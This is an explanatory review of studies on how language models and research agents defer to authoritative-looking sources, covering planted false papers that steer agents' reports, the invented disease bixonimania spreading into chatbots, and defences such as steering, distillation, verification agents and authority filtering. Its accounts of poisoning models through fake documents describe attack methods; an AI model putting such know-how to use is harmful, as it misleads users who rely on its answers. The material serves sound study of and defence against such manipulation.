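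Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a small difference between renowned and middling publishers and a larger drop for obscure ones. Both experiments therefore fit a model that discounts sources that look unreliable but gives little extra credit for prestige. If so, a planted false document that merely looks professional would be nearly as effective as one with a famous name on it.

Directness seems to matter more than either. When the researchers replaced one chain of records with a true report that stated the right answer outright, adoption of the wrong answer fell from 84.0% to 35.8%. When they gave GPT-5.4 all the records at once, it adopted the false answer in only 8 of 100 tasks. It could usually reconcile the evidence, so its failures came largely from searching too little. But in some of the runs the researchers inspected, the agent gave the false answer even after retrieving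 a record that refuted it.

### An invented disease in real chatbots

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition, bixonimania, to show her students how material gets into language models. She describes this in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She created a fake university and a fake researcher because she expected models to rank universities highly as sources, and she spread the false information through blogs and preprints (papers not yet peer-reviewed).

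The papers contained many signs that they were fake. The lead author's surname means roughly "loser", the methods section says that the whole paper is made up, and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. *Bixonimania* (2024), posted under the invented names Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, stayed on Preprints.org from 6 May 2024 until 10 April 2026, when the server withdrew it for "fabricated and non-authentic content".

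Chatbots nevertheless began to suggest the disease. When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out the common explanations and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, published by the international vaccine alliance Gavi, names ChatGPT and Gemini among the models that treated the condition as real. A peer-reviewed article also cited one of the papers and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, which Osmanovic Thunström believes made it look more real to the models.

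Her experiment doesn't show how much the fake university contributed, because she didn't plant a version without it. She reports that models picked up the blog posts as well as the preprints, so the academic presentation may not have been necessary. This surprised her, because she had expected the preprints to be filtered out and the few blog mentions to be too rare to register. Hardly anything else on the web mentioned the word, and a model asked about it had no accurate page to compare with the invented ones. Her account also doesn't separate what the chatbots had learned in training from what they found by searching.

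## Where does the deference come from, and can it be reduced?

Models probably learn much of their deference to sources from their training text, but no study has traced it there directly. Several remedies reduce the resulting errors, though none eliminates them. Some make a model rely less on who is speaking, while others make it rely more on sources, because a source's standing is often useful information.

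### Learning which sources to rely on

Some documents in a model's training text are more useful than others for predicting the rest. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that a Wikipedia article is likely to be more useful than a post on the forum 4chan. The paper tests whether a model can learn that a source is useful and then absorb more from it later.

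They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. The training text contained definitions, which link an alias to a person, and questions and answers about the alias. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random six-character strings that meant nothing to the model beforehand. The table shows the design with invented tags.

| Stage | Reliable tag ("kwojfa") | Unreliable tag ("bnuzet") |
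| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: definition | kwojfa xyz Cleopatra | bnuzet abc Socrates |
| 1: question and answer | What did xyz do? Queen | Where did abc live? In the UK |
| 2: new definition, no questions | kwojfa qwe Marie Curie | bnuzet rty Charles Darwin |
| Test | What did qwe do? | What did rty do? |

In the first stage, the answers always matched definitions with the reliable tag and never matched those with the unreliable one. In the second stage, all the definitions were correct, so only the tag could suggest which to rely on. The main model, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, answered the test questions better when the definition had the reliable tag. The difference was small but persisted across 20 repetitions with new tags and aliases. The model had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well during training, so the tag changed how much it used a definition to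 answer questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning*, because ordinary training changed how the model learned afterwards.

The difference grew as the tag became a better guide to accuracy. When the reliable tag was right most of the time, the model relied more on a false definition with that tag than on a true definition with the other tag, even though the training questions contradicted the false one. This is a simple form of authority bias. The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size.

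However, when asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on definitions with the reliable tag. It may have learned mainly to give less weight to the unreliable tag. That would match the research agents in the previous section, which gave less weight to obscure publishers and forum posts but little extra weight to prestigious sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't know the explanation, though, and the reliable tag came out ahead when they trained on both stages together.

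The experiment supports only part of the explanation. It concerns what a model stores in its parameters, which is different from what a search assistant does when it reads two conflicting pages. The tags were also far more consistent than anything on the web, where a newspaper is right about some things and wrong about others.

Some developers add consistent tags to training text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts information such as a page's web domain in front of each document. It traces the idea to CTRL, a 2019 model that learned to write in the style of a source when the prompt began with that source's code. It also describes an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who put a special token in front of synthetic biographies and found that the model memorised them better. They argued that the token helped the model recognise a high-quality source,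 much as a web address would. Simpler explanations are also possible, since any consistent marker could help a model tell one kind of text from another.

### Ranking websites by name

If models learn about sources from training text, they should be able to tell a prominent website from an obscure one by name alone. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026), which is unrelated to the benchmark by Khurana and colleagues, tested this on 10,000 web domains. It grouped the domains into ten levels by PageRank, a Google score that rises when important pages link to a site.

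Each test list contained ten domains, one from each level, and the model scored them all. The table gives the rank correlation between the model's order and the PageRank order, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no correlation. In the versions with text, the model also read an excerpt from each site.

| Model | Ten at once, name only | Ten at once, with text | One at a time, name only | One at a time, with text |
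| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

All five models ordered the domains fairly well from the names alone. Comparing the domains two at a time worked slightly better for the Qwen models, with correlations of up to 0.75, but it took dozens of comparisons per list instead of one request. When two domains were more than five levels apart, four of the five models picked the more prominent one at least 97.9% of the time. The fifth, Qwen3 8B, often failed to give its choice in the required format.

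Showing the text lowered the correlation in every model that scored ten domains at once, most of all in the small ones. Yao and colleagues suggest that several excerpts in one input dilute the model's attention and shift it towards surface features such as style. The last two columns support this, because text made much less difference when the model read one site at a time. Text also had little obvious way to help, since PageRank depends on links from other sites, which an excerpt doesn't show.

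The exception was pairs of domains with almost the same standing, where text raised accuracy a lot. Qwen3 32B went from 37.3% to 73.0% when it chose directly between the two. But random guessing should get about 50% on such pairs, and almost all scores without text were well below that. The paper doesn't explain why, so the gain is hard to interpret.

A second test used 22,000 basketball players, films and songs, and measured the standing of each by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. The best correlations were close to 0.9 for players and films but only about 0.5 for songs. The players and films had roughly five times as many Wikipedia links as the songs, and Yao and colleagues suggest that the models had read more about them. This fits an origin in training text, although the test measured fame, not authority on a subject.

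### What preference training might add

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on people's judgements of its answers. If people rate answers that look well sourced more highly, the model could learn to make its answers look well sourced, and perhaps to defer to passages that look that way.

There is little evidence that models learn this deference from the people who rate or annotate their training data. In the data that Hou and colleagues analysed, people preferred answers with more varied sources but not answers with more citations, though hurried raters may judge less carefully than those people did. Schuster and colleagues point to work by Malaviya and colleagues (2022) on how annotators' mental shortcuts carry over into data and models. That work makes it plausible that deference to institutions arises in this way, but doesn't show that it does.

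The argument also has a gap, because rewarding a model for writing citations does not directly explain why it would defer to authority when judging a claim. Preference training would explain this more directly if raters rewarded a model for agreeing with an expert whom the user had mentioned, as in the endorsement experiments.

Running the same test on a model before and after preference training could separate the two origins. Schuster and colleagues can't make this comparison because all 13 of their models had already been trained to follow instructions. The agreement between models from four families suggests a common cause. Overlapping web text in pretraining is the obvious candidate, but the cause could also be the similar methods developers use after pretraining.

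### Locating and subtracting authority inside a model

Mammen and colleagues looked for the effect in the models' internal activity. A language model processes its input in a stack of layers, each of which reads from and adds to a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*. Differences in this list can correspond to properties of the text. If expertise is one of these properties, an experimenter can estimate the direction that corresponds to it and subtract that direction while the model is running, a technique called *steering*.

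They wrote about 30 questions in each of three fields (science, medicine and law) and gave each one four correct answers in the style of the four ranks of endorser. A professor's answer about the gene-editing tool CRISPR describes "a genome-editing technology derived from the bacterial immune system". The school pupil's version compares it to find-and-replace in a word processor. The researchers then computed:

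```
authority vector at a layer =
      average activity on answers in the highest-ranked style
    − average activity on answers in the lowest-ranked style

steered activity = normal activity − authority vector
```

None of the answers carried a label such as "professor", but Mammen and colleagues report that subtracting the vector also reduced the effect of a labelled endorser. Style and label therefore probably share part of the same internal representation. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer on MedMCQA, subtracting the vector moved the models' accuracy back towards its level without any endorsement. Adding the vector made low-ranking endorsers more persuasive. Steering worked best in roughly the middle third of the layers, though the researchers didn't test the layers one by one.

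They show the recovery only in a chart, without giving the numbers. A complete recovery would be about 20 points on average, which is how much the models lost when the physician endorsed a wrong answer. They conclude that steering "neutralizes the bias", a stronger claim than their description elsewhere of movement towards the baseline.

The vector may not isolate expertise either. The professor's answers are formal and the pupil's are chatty, so the difference between them includes formality. One of the low-ranked answers begins "In my class", which identifies the speaker as a student even without a label. The paper also doesn't compare the vector with a random one of the same size, which would show whether any disturbance to the middle layers weakens the effect of the endorsement.

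The steering study's biggest omission is that it didn't test correct endorsements. On MedMCQA, a physician's correct endorsement had raised accuracy far more than an incorrect one lowered it. If steering weakens both effects equally, it could do more harm than good wherever physicians are usually right. The researchers also read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, so no model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Steering may work differently when models do.

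### What each remedy changes

Steering needs access to a model's internal activity, which users of commercial systems don't have. Other remedies intervene elsewhere, so their drawbacks differ.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to weigh sources | The prompt | A few extra sentences per request |
| Check of a finished report | The output | A second agent with its own searches |
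| Filtering by source | Which documents the model reads | One extra request to a model per question |
| Steering | Internal activity during use | Access to that activity and a small set of contrasting texts |
| Distillation | The parameters | Access to the parameters and a short training run |
| Training on credibility labels | The parameters and the input | Labels for the training data and for every document in use |

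### Instructions to weigh the sources

Schuster and colleagues tried to stop repetition from overriding the models' source preferences, so their remedies protect a preference for institutions. They told the models to identify which sources support each option and assess their credibility before deciding. In one version, they added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice."

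Both versions moved the answers back towards the original ranking, and the version with the added sentence worked slightly better. In most cases, the repeated social media table still won or came close enough to change the ranking. The instruction restored the original order only for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in its family. Warnings in the prompt worked better for the LLM judges that Wang and colleagues tested.

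Telling the model to take sources seriously can also backfire, because it may make the model more likely to believe a page that falsely claims to come from an agency. Schuster and colleagues used only accurate source labels and didn't test this.

### Training a model to ignore the second copy

Their stronger remedy was *knowledge distillation*, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). The teacher was Gemma 3 4B, and the student was the same model with about 16 million additional parameters. Training updated only the added parameters.

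1. The researchers took a pair of conflicting tables with a source on each, and made a second version in which one of the tables appeared twice.
2. The teacher read the version without repetition and gave its probabilities for the two answers.
3. The student read both versions.
4. Training penalised the student for differing from the teacher on either version.

The penalty weighted the repeated version four times as heavily:

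```
penalty = 0.2 × D(teacher on single copies, student on single copies)
        + 0.8 × D(teacher on single copies, student on repeated copy)
```

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher gives the government's answer a probability of 0.65, and the student does the same until the social media table appears twice, when its probability drops to 0.35. The first term is zero and the second is 0.8 × 0.186, or about 0.15. Training reduces this penalty by pushing the student's 0.35 back towards 0.65. The researchers finished with 200 steps on the first term alone, to preserve the original preferences.

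Training used only 1,500 pairs of tables, built from 12 fictional entities, with newspapers and private individuals as the sources. The tests used the other 361 entities, with government agencies and social media users as the sources, none of which had appeared in training. One training run took less than an hour on a single graphics card. The table compares the original model with the trained one, in percentage points, averaged over seven runs.

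| Government agency against | Measure | Original | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A table with no source | Preference for the agency | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| | Effect of repetition | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| A social media user | Preference for the agency | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| | Effect of repetition | 33.2 | 7.2 |

In the original model, repetition had a stronger effect than the preference for the agency in both comparisons, so the model favored the repeated table. After training, the preference had the stronger effect in both, but only by about two points against the social media user. A third copy might well make repetition the stronger effect again.

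The trained model was also told in its prompt to weigh sources, and the original model wasn't, so the published gains combine the effects of the two remedies. The instruction may explain why the preference for the agency over a social media user rose, because distillation alone was meant to leave preferences unchanged.

The training pairs contained exact copies of short tables, while a false story on the web usually spreads in different words. The student was also never trained on cases where repetition was useful evidence, such as two laboratories reaching the same result independently. A model that learned to discount all agreement would do worse on such cases. Schuster and colleagues say they don't know whether the method works on more realistic conflicts.

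### Verification by research agents

Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on research agents. The first is an instruction, added to the user's question, to treat everything the agent retrieves as unverified. The agent should support any claim that matters to the conclusion with a primary source or with independent, reliable sources, and should mark weaker claims as uncertain or leave them out. The instruction also warns against trusting claims because they "appear authoritative".

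The second defence checks the finished report. A new agent, running on the same model, picks out the important claims and searches for evidence on each one. It keeps claims that the evidence supports, corrects those it contradicts, and qualifies or removes the rest. It searches the same pool as the original agent, including the false documents, because a real system has no clean copy of the web to search.

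Zhu and colleagues tested both defences only in the DeerFlow framework, with up to three false papers from world-renowned institutions. The table gives the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion. Intern-S1-Pro had the highest rate of the three models in every row.

| Defence | Lowest rate among the three models | Intern-S1-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37% | 57% |
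| Check of the finished report | 20% | 58% |
| Both | 15% | 62% |

Each defence helped every model. Using both worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B, cutting the rate to 15% in one of them, but for Intern-S1-Pro it was no better than either defence alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the checking agent sometimes found the false papers again and accepted them. With 100 tasks per condition, the difference between 57% and 62% could also be chance. Intern-S1-Pro scores lowest of the three on the general ability index the researchers cite, so a check that relies on the model's own judgement may protect weaker models less.

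The three false papers came from different invented institutions and made the same claim. An agent that counts sources could treat them as the independent support the instruction calls for. Copying also misled the models in Schuster and colleagues' tables, but here the copies differ in wording and publisher, which makes them harder to recognise.

The results also don't show how verification affects true claims. An agent that removed every claim it couldn't confirm would have a low adoption rate but a nearly empty report.

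### Filtering documents by the standing of their source

Yao and colleagues used the ability to rank websites as a filter. They wrote 120 yes/no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, where less reputable sites may give plausible but wrong answers. One was whether drinking water with a meal dilutes the stomach's juices enough to affect digestion. For each question, they collected ten web pages from Bing, chosen to include sites with both high and low PageRank.

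The model first scored the ten web addresses for authority without seeing the question or the pages. Only the highest-scoring pages went to the model that answered. The researchers compared this with filters that scored each page's relevance to the question or its usefulness for answering it. The table averages the results over the five models.

| Pages kept | Relevance filter | Usefulness filter | Authority filter |
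| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 48.7% | 55.5% | 68.2% |
| 3 | 50.3% | 57.8% | 69.7% |
| 5 | 50.7% | 57.2% | 69.7% |

With no filter, average accuracy was 55.0%, not much better than guessing. The authority filter helped every model and raised the average by 13 to 15 points. Filtering by relevance lowered the average. In ConflictingQA, models already gave too much weight to relevance, and on questions like these a page written to push a myth may be as relevant as a hospital's page.

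The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Three of the five models scored exactly the same with three pages as with five under all three filters, which is odd if the models received the two extra pages. One published score, 71.76%, isn't possible on 120 questions, so some figures may contain errors or leave out questions. The researchers also chose subjects and pages with misinformation in mind, so a site's standing was probably a better guide to the truth than in an ordinary search.

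A page's author can fake a label in the text, whereas the address comes from the retrieval system. But one domain can host both good and bad material. The fake bixonimania papers were on a preprint server, and a filter that scores the whole server would treat them like every other paper there. Yao and colleagues also warn that PageRank can undervalue a respected specialist blog, or an official website that few other sites link to.

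### Training on credibility labels

According to Yao and colleagues' summary, Pan and colleagues addressed the problem more directly in *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024). They fine-tuned models on text with explicit credibility labels that covered several qualities, including the authority of the source. The models could learn from these labels to give less weight to documents marked as unreliable. This resembles the first stage of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, except that the developer chose the labels and their meaning.

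Two methods from 2025 also reduce the influence of unreliable documents. *CrAM* (Deng and colleagues) modifies the model's attention, which determines how much each part of the input affects the output, according to a document's credibility. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang and colleagues) estimates how reliable the sources are. Yao and colleagues describe these methods as relying on scores assigned in advance or on inconsistencies between sources.

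Both kinds of signal have weaknesses. Scores assigned in advance depend on the judgment of whoever assigns them, and a model that has learned to trust a label will trust a wrong one too. Comparing sources avoids the need for a rater, but websites that copy one another will also agree. A system that treats agreement as a sign of reliability would first need to work out which sources are independent.
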